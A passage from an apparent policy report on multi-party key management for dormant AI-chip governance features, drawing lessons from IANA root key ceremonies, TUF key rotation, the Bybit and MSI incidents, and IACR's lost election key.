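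IANA holds only about four root key ceremonies a year, according to its *Root KSK Ceremonies*, and typically uses the key at each one to sign a set of working keys. Verisign, a US company, then uses those working keys for three months to sign the address data. Chip signers could similarly use an offline key to approve a new online key each quarter, and the online key to sign routine licence renewals.

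The root key is stored in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that generate keys and sign with them internally. IANA keeps HSMs in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven crypto officers from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to take part before an HSM will sign. Another seven outsiders, the recovery key share holders, hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups. Any five of them can rebuild that key, but to recover the root key they would also need the backups, which stay in the sites' safes.

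At a signing ceremony, the participants work through a script:

1. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers open the safes that contain the HSMs and the officers' credentials.
3. Three crypto officers unlock their deposit boxes with their own physical keys and take out the credentials.
4. The officers' credentials go into the HSM one at a time to activate it.
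5. The participants check that the hash of Verisign's request matches the one Verisign supplied, and the HSM signs the working keys.
6. Staff shut down the HSM, seal the equipment in numbered tamper-evident bags and return it to the safes.

IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live, and the officers publicly attest to what they saw. The smartcards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the policy. The PIN doesn't need to be secret because the boxes, safes and witnesses provide the protection.

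A ceremony therefore needs at least seven people in four roles. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets a target that, if each trusted person has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude should be less than one in a million. At that rate, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about one in 266, so the officers provide only part of this protection. The rest comes from the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers, who work for the operator and might all obey the same order.

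The operator can also proceed without the officers in an emergency. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes if the officers are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire. If neither site is accessible, staff can generate a temporary root key elsewhere and publish it. The officers can therefore witness and delay use of the root key, but they have no firm veto.

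For AI chips, the root key is a good model for how one state could guard its own key, but a poor one for how five states could share control. The officers are volunteers who help one operator do a job they all want done. They don't vote on policy, and resolvers receive a single signature that doesn't show which officers attended. Rival states would be deciding whether to restrict each other's computers, and none would accept a host that could drill open its box. If the five states signed separately, each would need its own safes, staff and backups.

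### Starting a key

A new signer would first hold a key ceremony to generate its key pair inside a hardware security module (HSM). The private key stays in the device, and the public key goes to the other signers and eventually into the chips. Other governments may want to send witnesses, because the public key doesn't show whether the private key was ever outside the HSM. A state might refuse to let them into a secure facility. The other signers would then have to decide how much one badly kept key matters, given that forging an approval under a 3-of-5 rule takes three keys.

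Before anyone adds a new signer's public key to a list, the signer should prove that they have the private key by signing a fresh random message. This catches clerical mistakes as well as fraud. If a list contained one public key that nobody could sign with, a 3-of-5 rule would need three signatures from the other four parties. If each party had a 10% chance of being unavailable, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of blockage would rise from 0.86% to 5.2%, and people might not notice the problem until a vote failed.

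IANA makes two encrypted backups for each site when it generates a root key. Staff seal the backups in tamper-evident bags and carry them to the other site. The key can't enter service until every copy has arrived and been stored. If staff lose track of a copy on the way, IANA treats the key as compromised and doesn't use it. Chip designers should likewise put a signer's public key into silicon only after the private key's backups are safe, because a key is easy to abandon before any chip relies on it.

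IANA has abandoned a key at that stage. In April 2023 it generated a key to replace the one used for signing since 2018, and in July it copied the new key to the second site. ICANN then had to upgrade to new HSMs, which required a new key, so IANA generated another in April 2024. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists the 2023 key as "Abandoned". No resolver had been configured to trust it, so nobody outside the operation had to do anything. If a chipmaker abandoned a key it had already burned into fuses, every chip would need a new list of signers.

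### The work that continues without an activation

A dormant feature may never be activated, but its signers would still have most of the work of the root key's operators.

| Task | Practice for the root key | Work for a signer whose feature stays dormant |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | About four ceremonies a year | Rehearsals with test messages |
| Checking that people still have their shares | Yearly, with proof from each recovery holder | The same |
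| Replacing people | 14 replacements among 21 outside posts from 2022 to 2025 | A handover whenever someone leaves |
| Replacing HSMs | After about four and a half to seven years | About the same |
| Reviewing procedures | Yearly | The same |
| Destroying an old key | At each site's next ceremony, once the key has been out of use for 30 days | Whenever the signer changes its key or leaves |

The staffing and hardware figures come from counting entries in IANA's list of ceremonies. At that rate of turnover, an outsider serves for about six years on average. Replacing a person does not change the public key. The new officer receives a deposit-box key or a credential, and resolvers are unaffected. The same would be true if a government replaced its key custodians, so chips would need a new list only when the signer's key changes.

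Replacing an HSM is usually invisible too, provided that staff can move the key to the new one. LMS, the hash-based scheme recommended above for activation messages, is an exception because NIST's current rules forbid an LMS private key from leaving its HSM. A signer would therefore need a new key each time it replaced its HSM. If five signers each did this every four and a half to seven years, at different times, chips would need a new list of keys roughly once a year. The signers could make these updates less frequent by replacing their HSMs together and changing all five keys in one list. ML-DSA doesn't have this restriction, which is an advantage unless NIST relaxes the LMS rules.

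Rehearsals matter more for chip signers than for IANA, because IANA uses its root key regularly. IANA had scheduled its fortieth ceremony for 12 February 2020 at El Segundo. During maintenance the day before, staff discovered that the lock on one of the safes had failed, and a locksmith had to drill it open. The ceremony took place on the 16th, four days late. Verisign didn't need the resulting signatures until the start of April, so the original schedule had left a margin of about seven weeks. If IANA had opened its safes only once in five years, it might have found the broken lock on the day it needed the key.

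A rehearsal should go through the whole procedure, including opening the safes and producing a signature. The test message needs a command code that every production chip rejects, since the rehearsal could otherwise leave behind a valid activation message. IANA similarly limits its root key, which staff may use only to sign the set of root keys or to prove that they possess it.

The pandemic tested IANA's arrangements for a longer disruption. At the April 2020 ceremony, which people attended remotely, IANA used the root key to sign working keys for three quarters instead of one. The next ceremony, in February 2021, covered another three. Under IANA's policy, signatures must normally expire within 180 days, but the operator can make an exception if it doubts it can hold later ceremonies on time. It then stores the extra signatures and releases them as they fall due.

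Chip signers could prepare licence renewals in advance in the same way. But whoever guards the stored renewals can release one without asking the signers again, so a member that changes its mind after signing may be too late to stop the release.

### Changing the root key

Replacing a key that other people's devices trust takes much longer than replacing the people who guard it. Many DNS resolvers automatically accept a new root key after seeing it for 30 days in data signed with the old key.

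ICANN planned the first change for 11 October 2017 but postponed it after seeing confusing signals at the root servers, where resolvers report which keys they trust. It made the change on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and no sign that a significant number of users had suffered lasting problems.

The second change took place on 11 October 2026. The new key had been available to resolvers for 21 months, and ICANN said in July that more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports had accepted it. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

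*Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, describes two of the problems that users reported. On some mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, signed domains stopped resolving and email got stuck. An ASUS router owner found that the firmware contained only the old key, so lookups failed whenever signature checking was on. These are single reports from user forums and don't show how common the failures were.

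The router's problem is similar to that of an AI chip in a warehouse. A device that was switched off during those 21 months can't get the new key through the automatic procedure, because the old key no longer signs the data that contains the new one. Its owner needs new software from the manufacturer. A high adoption figure among resolvers that send reports also excludes devices that don't. Chips with dormant attestation would be missed in the same way, because the feature that could report which list of signers they trust would be switched off.

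IANA now aims to change the root key every three years, partly to make sure that software and procedures can handle a change. So far it has changed the key twice in 16 years. Chip signers have a similar reason to issue a new list every few years, even if the membership stays the same, because a mechanism nobody has used for a decade may fail when a state leaves.

### Replacing a signer on the chip's list

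The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for protecting software updates, has a rule for changing trusted keys that avoids the router's problem. Each version of its root file lists the trusted keys and the thresholds. A device accepts the next version only if the signatures on it meet both the old list's threshold and the new list's. A signer on both lists counts towards both thresholds.

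Suppose a chip has list 7, which names states A, B, C, D and E and requires three signatures. E leaves the treaty and F joins, so list 8 names A, B, C, D and F.

| Signatures on list 8 | Valid under list 7 | Valid under list 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | Accepted |
| A, B, F | 2 | 3 | Refused |
| A, B, E | 3 | 2 | Refused |
| A, B, E, F | 3 | 3 | Accepted |

The old threshold prevents a newcomer from helping to approve its own admission. The new threshold shows that enough members of the new group have working keys, so an outgoing majority can't transfer control of the chip to a list of keys that nobody can use. TUF would accept the signatures in the first row even if F had lost its key, so the treaty should separately require F to prove possession of its key.

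Any three of the other four states can approve the change without E's consent. Changing the list would be harder if it required four signatures, because A, B, C and D would all have to sign if E refused. If each state had a 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance of failure would be about 34%, compared with 5.2% under a threshold of three.

Now suppose D leaves as well and G joins. List 9 names A, B, C, F and G, and A, B and F sign it. A running chip with list 8 finds three valid signatures and accepts the new list. A chip that has been in storage since list 7 has no key for F, so it finds only two valid signatures and rejects the list. Its owner has to supply list 8 first. Once the chip accepts list 8, it has F's key and can accept list 9.

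Someone has to keep every list with its signatures, because older chips couldn't catch up if one were missing. With ML-DSA-44, a list of five keys and three signatures takes about 14 kB, so a chip that had missed 20 changes would need less than 300 kB of files, which an operator could deliver on a physical drive. TUF checks the expiry date only on the newest list, so it doesn't matter that list 8 expired while the chip was in its box.

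The chain has a serious weakness, however. If C later left too, C, D and E would all be former members but would still form a full quorum for a chip with list 7. They could sign an activation message for it, or a false list 8 that put them in permanent control. An expiry date wouldn't prevent this because they could write a later date on their own list. The best protection is to update stored chips before they go on sale, and to record the latest list number in fuses so that the chips can't return to an older list.

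Former members should also destroy their old private keys. Chips in storage can still accept list 8 afterwards, because its signatures remain valid after the keys that made them are gone. As with old shares of a threshold key, nobody can prove that no copy survives. It would be enough here for one of C, D and E to destroy their key, since the other two would then need help from A or B.

### A leaked key that hardware still trusts

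The leak of MSI's keys shows what happens when hardware has no way to replace a key. MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and motherboards, used Intel Boot Guard on some of its products. A computer's manufacturer chooses a key and burns a hash of it into fuses, and Boot Guard checks the computer's start-up firmware against that key. In spring 2023, the ransomware group Money Message stole files from MSI and published them.

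The firmware security company Binarly examined the files and found private keys for signing the firmware images of 57 MSI products and Boot Guard private keys for 116 MSI products. Binarly reported that the leak also affected devices from other manufacturers, including Lenovo and Supermicro. Intel pointed out that manufacturers generate their own Boot Guard keys and that the leaked ones weren't Intel's signing keys.

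MSI could sign later firmware with different keys, but it couldn't change the fuses in machines it had already sold, so those machines would still accept start-up firmware signed with the leaked Boot Guard key. An attacker also has to write the altered firmware to the machine, which gives an ordinary PC owner some protection. This requirement does little to protect a governance feature, because the attacker may be the machine's owner, who can write anything to its memory.

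An HSM would have prevented the intruders from copying the keys as files, but it might not have stopped them from using the keys. An HSM connected to a company's network signs for anyone who controls the system that sends it requests. The Ronin attackers got their fifth signature in much the same way. This is a strong reason to keep activation keys offline, as IANA does with the root key.

Requiring several signatures gives the signers time to respond to a leak. After one of five keys leaks, a thief needs two more keys instead of three. Under the earlier assumption that each key has a 5% chance of misuse, the risk of an unauthorised approval rises from 0.12% to 1.4%. That is about 12 times higher, but still below the 5% risk of relying on a single key that hasn't leaked. The other signers can then issue a new list of keys that omits the stolen one. Chips whose keys are in mask read-only memory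 can't accept the new list, so they remain at the higher risk permanently, as does any chip whose owner keeps the list from reaching it.

### Staff and cost

The root key involves 21 outsiders and at least seven people at each ceremony. If each participant spends two days on a ceremony, including travel, four ceremonies a year take at least 56 working days in total. Two rehearsals a year, one at each site, would take a chip signer about 28 working days in total. The ceremonies are probably the smaller part of the work. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists 16 supporting documents, from a password policy to a plan for handing the operation to a successor, and a committee reviews them every year. An outside firm also does an annual audit, and IANA repeats background checks on trusted staff at least every five years.

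These documents specify the work but not its cost, and no government appears to have published a budget for guarding an AI chip key, so any estimate depends on assumed prices. Suppose each signer employs three specialists at $200,000 a year each and spends another $400,000 a year on two secure rooms, HSMs, travel and an audit. Each signer would then spend $1 million a year, and five signers would spend $50 million over ten years. A million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, so guarding the keys would add less than 0.2%. Even if it cost five times as much, it would add less than 1%.

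The cost could still be a strain for a small state, which is another reason for small states to join a bloc that holds one key. A government that already guards military or diplomatic keys could spend less by using the same rooms and staff, but its signing key would then depend on the same people and equipment as its other secrets.

Keeping the work going may be harder than funding it. If IANA missed a few key ceremonies, signatures would expire and parts of the internet would stop working, so its managers have a reason to fund the next one. If a government stopped rehearsing with an activation key, nothing would stop working, and the other signers would find out only if they required every signer to prove each year that it still held its key. This proof would take one signature from each signer and would reveal a lost key while there was still time to replace it.

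## Approving, delivering and confirming an activation

Suppose a manufacturer sells a million AI chips of one model between 2028 and 2030. Attestation works from the day of sale, but metering is dormant. The five signers are treaty members A, B and C, a regulator and the manufacturer. Any four can activate metering, so at least two treaty members have to agree and no single signer has a veto.

In March 2031, member A suspects that some owners are running larger computations than the treaty allows and proposes turning on metering. The chips would count their operations and include the total in their attestation reports, but would keep running whatever the total. The metering code in the chips has a known flaw, so the proposal also includes a corrected firmware release, version 14. The activation message contains the hash of version 14, so nobody can pair the message with different code.

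| Step | Who is responsible | What they check | When they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, day 0 | Member A | The text names one command, one chip model and all the settings | Signers disagree about what the text means |
| Review, days 1–30 | Teams from A, B and the regulator | The firmware file matches the published source, which only counts and reports | They find a difference nobody can explain, or code that could slow a chip or expose data |
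| Trial, days 31–44 | The manufacturer, with observers from the regulator | 3,000 chips keep working and count correctly | The new code makes a chip fail |
| Signing, days 45–51 | Each signer separately | The message on its own display matches the reviewed text | Any field or hash differs |
| Waiting period, days 52–81 | Operators of public logs | Anyone can read the message and its signatures | Two signers cancel the message |
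| Delivery, from day 82 | Chip owners | Each chip accepts the firmware and the message | Chips fail more often than in the trial |
| Confirmation, to day 180 | The regulator | Every chip sold has sent a report or has a documented explanation | Too many chips are missing to declare the activation complete |

The manufacturer writes the firmware, so other signers review it. The regulator does the final count because the owners and the manufacturer might both prefer a number that makes them look good.

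### Checking the firmware

People can read source code, but a chip runs the file compiled from it, so a manufacturer could publish harmless source code and ship a file compiled from something else. Reproducible builds guard against this. The manufacturer publishes the exact compiler version and settings and removes anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compilation or the order of the files. Anyone who compiles the source then gets exactly the same file. In the example, three teams compile version 14 on their own machines and compare the hashes of their files with the manufacturer's.

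A compromised compiler could insert the same back door into every team's file, and the hashes would still match. One team can test for this by rebuilding the compiler from the compiler's source code, starting with an unrelated compiler, and checking that the result matches the compiler the other teams used.

Matching files don't show that the code is good, so the teams also have to read it, probably with different concerns. Member A wants to know whether an owner could evade the meter, while a country that owns many of the chips will look harder for code that could slow the chips down.

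A mistake at this stage is difficult to undo. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, notes that owners can keep exploiting a flawed release on any chip they last updated before that release came out. If version 14 had a serious flaw and version 15 fixed it, an owner still on version 13 could install version 14 and stay there, because version 14's signatures would remain valid.

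Nobody can recompile the metering circuits, so Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and photographing the circuits of some of them in great detail. If 1,000 of the million chips had altered circuits, the sample would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

### The Bybit theft

Careful review is useless if the signers then sign something other than what they reviewed. This happened to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the resulting theft of about $1.5 billion to North Korea.

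Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed signatures from at least three authorised people. The signers used a web interface from an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}, and believed they were approving a routine transfer out of storage. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that they actually approved a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

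The attackers got in through a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer, according to a statement from the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025). The security firm Sygnia, quoted in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, found that they had inserted code into Safe{Wallet}'s website to target Bybit's signers. The website worked normally for everyone else. When a signer approved a transaction, the code replaced it just before the signature and then displayed the original again. Bybit required three signatures, but all three signers relied on the same website, so the attackers could deceive them all without stealing any signing keys.

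Comparing the code Safe{Wallet}'s website delivered with a fresh build from the published source could have exposed the change. Reviewing the source more carefully would not have prevented the theft, because outside researchers examined it and found no vulnerabilities, according to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation.

Five days after the theft, Safe{Wallet} began attaching signed attestations to its releases. An outside researcher welcomed this in *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* (2025) but found gaps that an attacker with a developer's login could use. Such an attestation shows which system built a file, so it offers little protection if the attacker can put malicious source code into that system.

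The signers could also have noticed the switch on their signing devices. Some devices would have requested a signature without showing the transaction's fields. Others would have shown the fields, but these included a long string of code that few people could interpret. Bybit had also approved a transaction of the same unusual type a month earlier, so even an attentive signer might have let this one through. Rivas and colleagues criticise the signers for trusting the website, but also argue that security planners should expect people to sign things they haven't read.

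### Showing signers what they are signing

An activation message can be much easier to read than Bybit's transaction. It has a handful of fixed fields, which a signing device can display in ordinary words, such as "switch on metering, model X, no limit, starts on day 82". Rivas and colleagues similarly argue that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that allowed only the kinds of transfer it needed. The firmware is harder to show because a display can give only its hash. The signer should compare this hash with a printed copy from its own review team, since a hash on the proposer's website could come from an attacker.

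Each signing device should be offline and should sign exactly the data it displays. Under a k-of-n rule, no supplier should provide devices to more than k−1 signers, and the same limit should apply to whoever writes the display software or maintains the devices. For example, suppose four of five signers must approve, and one supplier serves three of them while another serves the other two. An attacker who controls the first supplier can trick three signers, one fewer than required. The attacker could still make the vote fail by disabling those devices, but a failed vote can be repeated.

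Before releasing a signature, each signer can use a second device to check that it matches the text its team reviewed. This check takes little effort and would have caught the trick used on Bybit, where the signature didn't match the transaction on the screen. Rivas and colleagues found that Safe{Wallet}'s servers now reject such mismatches, and they also suggest an internal service that compares every transaction with preset rules. A chip signer could use a similar service to reject any message that replaces a signer during a session called to activate metering.

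### Trying it on a few chips

The trial needs its own activation message, with four signatures, for 3,000 chips whose owners have volunteered. If the chips normally reject messages that target specific serial numbers, designers would have to make an exception for chips whose owners consent.

The number of chips in the trial depends on how rare a fault the signers want to find. If version 14 disabled one chip in 1,000, a trial on 100 chips would have about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, while a trial on 3,000 would have 95%. Without a trial, the fault would disable about 1,000 of the million chips.

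A trial can also be too short to reveal a fault. For example, a 64-bit counter that recorded single operations at 10<sup>15</sup> a second would overflow and restart from zero after about five hours, which a one-hour test would miss.

### Public logs and the waiting period

After signing, the parties publish the message in a public log, a list that its operator can add to but can't secretly rewrite. The operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which it signs. Changing an old entry would change the final hash, and anyone who had kept an earlier final hash could detect this. Ten hashes are enough to prove that a log of about 1,000 entries contains a particular message. This proof is small enough to send with the message to a chip that has no internet connection.

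If the chip requires this proof of publication in the log, a secret activation message won't work even with four genuine signatures. It also becomes less important to know what else the signers may have signed. Petrie and Aarne note that showing a signature proves that a party signed an update, but proving that a party did not sign one would probably take evidence from every device that holds its private key. The same rule would help against secretly signed licence extensions.

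The log operator gains some power because it could refuse to publish a message. To limit this power, chips could accept proofs from any two of four logs in different countries. Dalrymple would allow an otherwise public policy to include some confidential data, such as material for testing AI models. A log could publish a hash of that data.

The 30-day waiting period gives owners time to test the update on spare machines and outsiders time to look for flaws. It also gives a signer time to notice its signature on a message it never approved. Any two signers should be able to cancel during this period. Two refusals would have been enough to block the vote, so this doesn't increase anyone's veto power. For example, if the regulator had opposed activation and B then found a serious fault, they could cancel it together.

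The chip has to enforce the waiting period. In the Bybit theft, the attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves, because the wallet accepted any transaction with valid signatures, no matter who sent it. An activation message would also work no matter who delivered it, so a promise among the signers to wait wouldn't be enough. The chip needs a trustworthy clock and a date in the log's proof, and it should refuse to switch metering on until 30 days after that date.

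### When 81 days is too long

This timetable sacrifices a lot of speed. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40% of that rate, would perform about 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 81 days, and the treaty's meter would record none of them. Petrie and Aarne use 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an example limit for one workload, so the owner could finish nearly three workloads of that size. If the rules could change in ten minutes, as Dalrymple wants, the cluster would perform only about 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations before the change.

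Nobody can review new firmware in ten minutes, but the signers could complete the review and the trial before an emergency, because neither depends on what the emergency is. They could do both soon after the chips go on sale and repeat them for each new firmware version. An activation would then require only the signing and the waiting period. With officials on call, signing might take hours instead of a week.

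The chip could also skip the waiting period if all five signers approved, rather than the usual four. One absent or unwilling signer could then delay activation by 30 days but couldn't prevent it. If each signer had a 10% chance of being unavailable, as in the earlier illustration, all five would be available 59% of the time. The shortcut would be least useful when a signer had caused the emergency, since that signer would presumably refuse.

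A ten-minute update also has to reach the chips within ten minutes. Dalrymple envisages a broadcast that enters each data centre through a data diode, a device that physically restricts data to one direction. An owner could still unplug the feed. To prevent that, the chips would have to stop whenever the feed did, so even a feed that worked 99.9% of the time would leave them stopped for almost nine hours a year. If the chips instead tolerated a day without the feed, accidental outages would do less harm, but an owner could unplug it and ignore an emergency rule for a day. Ten minutes is therefore realistic for owners who cooperate, but much less so for those the rule is most likely to target.

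### Getting the message into the chips

The message becomes usable on day 82, but it still has to reach the million chips, which other people hold. The simplest method, according to Petrie and Aarne, is to publish the signed update and let operators install it if and when they choose. An owner who is hiding a large computation probably won't install it.

Their alternative is to make each chip depend on a periodic licence that sets a minimum firmware version. A chip with older firmware stops, as it would without a licence. Suppose the chips in the example already needed a new licence every three months. From day 82, every new licence would require version 14. A chip whose licence ran until day 150 could keep using version 13 until then, but would need version 14 to use its next licence. By about day 172, every licensed chip would have either updated or stopped. The licence could also require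 the chip to have accepted the latest activation message.

An offline chip can receive the firmware, activation message and licence on one physical drive or through a data diode. For chips that need individual licences, Petrie suggests that the owner collect the chips' identity numbers and email them to the regulator.

Shorter licences make new rules take effect sooner but create more work for operators. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions of the firmware might last only a month, so that bugs don't persist for long, and that later versions could last longer. Owners might also stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. With four unused three-month licences, a chip could run for a year without adopting new rules. Petrie proposes that the regulator require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. A fixed expiry date on each licence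 would also prevent stockpiling, if the chip had a secure clock.

The chips in the example can't use any of this, because they were sold without a licence requirement. Adding licensing as another dormant feature wouldn't help, because a chip would stop for lack of a licence only after licensing had been activated. The owner could prevent that by never delivering the activation message.

The manufacturer can avoid this problem only by selling the chip with an expiry. For instance, the chip could stop after three years unless it received a message that either activated licensing or extended the dormant period. But the buyer would then depend on the signers from the start, and would lose the main attraction of a dormant feature. Falling back to a baseline ruleset at expiry would be less drastic than stopping. Enforcement could still be slow, because the owner of a chip sold in mid-2030 could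 ignore the March 2031 proposal until mid-2033.

Without an expiry, the signers have to rely on pressure from outside the chip. Besides the conditions on warranties and future sales that Petrie suggests, governments could require installation by law. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with newer firmware could block the sharing of advanced AI models with chips that can't prove they have that firmware. Metered chips could also be designed not to join a cluster with unmetered ones. This would matter to an owner who needed to work with others, but less to one with 50,000 unmetered chips, who could connect them to each other.

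### Finding out which chips have activated

To confirm an activation, the regulator sends each chip a new random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old report. The chip returns a signed report that includes the number, the chip's identity and firmware version, and whether metering is on. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of the chips' public keys.

The report should also give the oldest firmware version the chip would still accept, to show that rollback protection is in force. Petrie notes that current attestation reports may not include this version number, in which case the manufacturer would need to add it.

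A dishonest manufacturer could help a favoured customer by adding nonexistent chips to the list and producing reports for those chips. Publishing a hash of the list in the public logs when the chips go on sale would make later additions visible. The signers could then compare the number of chips on the list with production records.

Chips behind a data diode can receive the activation message but can't send a report back through it. Someone could bring the reports out, but an operator guarding a secret AI model would want to inspect them before they left the building. At about 3 kB each, reports from 100,000 chips would take up 300 MB. Inspectors could instead check the reports on site.

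Suppose that 940,000 chips have reported by day 180 that metering is on, 25,000 have reported that it is still off, and 35,000 haven't reported at all. The regulator knows who owns the 25,000 and can ask why metering is off. The other 35,000 are harder to deal with. Some will be broken, scrapped or in storage, but Aarne and Petrie warn that an owner could claim its chips were lost in transit when it had smuggled them to a secret data centre.

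Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, but might miss smaller ones. An owner could split 35,000 such chips among four buildings and keep each below that size. Ownership records also have gaps. The paper cites Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

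They argue that if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. For a dormant feature, this means recording each chip's owner at the time of sale, years before anyone proposes activation. The regulator can then ask the last known owner of each chip that hasn't responded for evidence of what happened to it. If a company says it scrapped 5,000 chips, an inspector can choose 30 serial numbers at random and ask to see the remains. If the company had diverted 10% of the chips, the inspector would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30 missing.

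If licensing were active, the regulator could stop issuing licences for the missing chips, as Petrie suggests. With only metering active, it can't stop the chips remotely, but it can report their owner to the treaty members, who may refuse to sell that owner more chips.

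## Preventing deadlock and recovering from lost keys

Suppose on day 51 of the metering example only three of the five signatures have arrived, one fewer than the chips require. The regulator's signing device may have failed, member B may have changed its mind about metering, or the manufacturer may have gone bankrupt, leaving nobody entitled to sign for it. A chip can't distinguish these situations, because it receives three valid signatures in each case. The signers have to find out which one they face, since a remedy for one can make another worse.

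### Why a signature is missing

| | The signer cannot sign | The signer will not sign | The signer no longer exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An HSM breaks and the backups don't work | A government opposes the decision | A regulator closes or a company goes bankrupt |
| How the others can tell | It wants to approve but can't sign a test message | It signs the test message but not the real one | No recognised body can answer for the key |
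| Before activation | The feature may stay dormant until the signer has a new key | The feature may stay dormant for as long as the objection lasts | Every later vote starts one signature short |
| After licensing is active | Chips stop at expiry if too few others can renew | The signer may be able to demand something in return for renewal | Renewals have a smaller margin until the list changes |
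| Remedy | A new key for the same signer | Negotiation, or a rule that lets the others proceed | A new list without that signer |

A signer that opposes a decision might pretend to have lost its key, because a technical fault draws less criticism than a veto. The others can respond by giving it a new key. If enough of them can change the list of accepted keys without its help, the signer can delay the decision this way but can't block it permanently.

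A signer's key may still work after the signer ceases to exist. A liquidator could find a bankrupt manufacturer's key in a safe, and if a state split in two, each half might hold a backup and claim the state's place as a signer. The chips would accept a signature from any of them. The treaty therefore needs to specify in advance who decides on a successor, and the signers should remove the old key even if nobody has used it for years.

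A deadlock becomes urgent once licensing is active, because each licence has an expiry date. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) discusses states that voluntarily bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed time. It suggests that each state promise to renew well before its commitment lapses, so that the others have some warning if it intends to leave. An early deadline would suit licences too. If the signatures for a licence that starts on 1 July are due on 1 June, the signers have a month to find out why one is missing.

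### A lost key and a deleted library

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) has elected board members since 2010 with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. In 2025, three trustees each held part of the key material for decrypting the result, and all three had to take part. IACR (2025) explains that this prevented any two of them from working out the result or reading individual votes without the third.

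One trustee then irretrievably lost his private key. The election's public page showed that the other two had supplied their shares, but nobody could decrypt the result without the third. IACR declared the election void and ran a new one with the same candidates from 21 November to 20 December. It also announced that any two of the three trustees would be enough in future, and that all of them would receive a written procedure for before and during an election. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a paper on electronic voting, confirms that IACR has since introduced the 2-of-3 rule.

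Heise's *WTF* remarks that these cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The new rule accepts a higher risk of collusion, because any two trustees can now read the ballots together. With the illustrative figures used earlier, replacing 3-of-3 with 2-of-3 cuts the chance of blockage from 27.1% to 2.8% but raises the chance of misuse from 0.0125% to 0.73%.

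A lost signing key is easier to replace than a lost decryption key. In the IACR election, the ballots couldn't be decrypted without the missing trustee's share, so appointing another trustee would not have helped. Someone else can sign an activation message, provided the remaining signers can still change the list of authorized signers. Under a strict 3-of-3 rule they can't, and recovery is then harder than it was for the election, because IACR could ask its members to vote again but a chipmaker can't remake a million chips with new keys in their fuses.

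In 2017, owners of wallets made by Parity, an Ethereum software company, lost access to their money without losing any keys. Each payment from these wallets required signatures from several owners. The wallets contained little code and relied on one shared library for essential functions such as sending money. Parity published the library on 20 July, one day after a theft from its earlier wallets, but didn't initialise it, so anyone could claim to be its owner, according to the law firm Proskauer.

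On 6 November, a user experimenting with the earlier attack claimed ownership of the library and then deleted it, according to Condon's *Postmortem*. The user reported the accident on GitHub under the title *anyone can kill your contract*, where another participant noticed that the number of required signatures had been set to zero. The deletion left the wallets without any code for sending money, which froze the ether in them, though nobody stole any. CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune* gives the frozen amount as 513,774.16 ether, which Condon values at about $154 million.

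Parity then asked for a change to Ethereum itself. A draft on GitHub described four ways to put new code at the address of a deleted contract. Hacking Distributed (2017), a blog by security researchers, urged caution about the security consequences. Whoever is allowed to choose the new code controls everything that still depends on the old address, so this kind of rescue needs its own approval rule.

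A later proposal, EIP-999, would have restored only Parity's library. One opponent in the forum discussion of *EIP-999* argued that Parity had designed its wallets to depend permanently on this library, and that having a lot of money shouldn't get people special treatment. In March 2019, Fortune (2019) reported that Parity's arguments for a rescue had so far failed, although Parity's chief executive thought a recent upgrade to Ethereum had strengthened the case.

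Parity's wallet owners could not have moved their money even with every signature. A firmware update that broke the code for counting signatures would likewise prevent signers from activating an AI chip's governance features. The chip should therefore keep its old copy of that code until the new copy has correctly accepted one test message and rejected another. Factories should also check that no chip leaves with an empty signer list or a threshold of zero.

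Ethereum's users could have restored the library if enough of them had adopted the change, but by then everyone knew who would benefit. Treaty members would face the same problem if they waited until a key was missing to discuss recovery. They are more likely to agree on a fair rule before anyone knows whose chips it will save.

### Expiry and extension among three blocs

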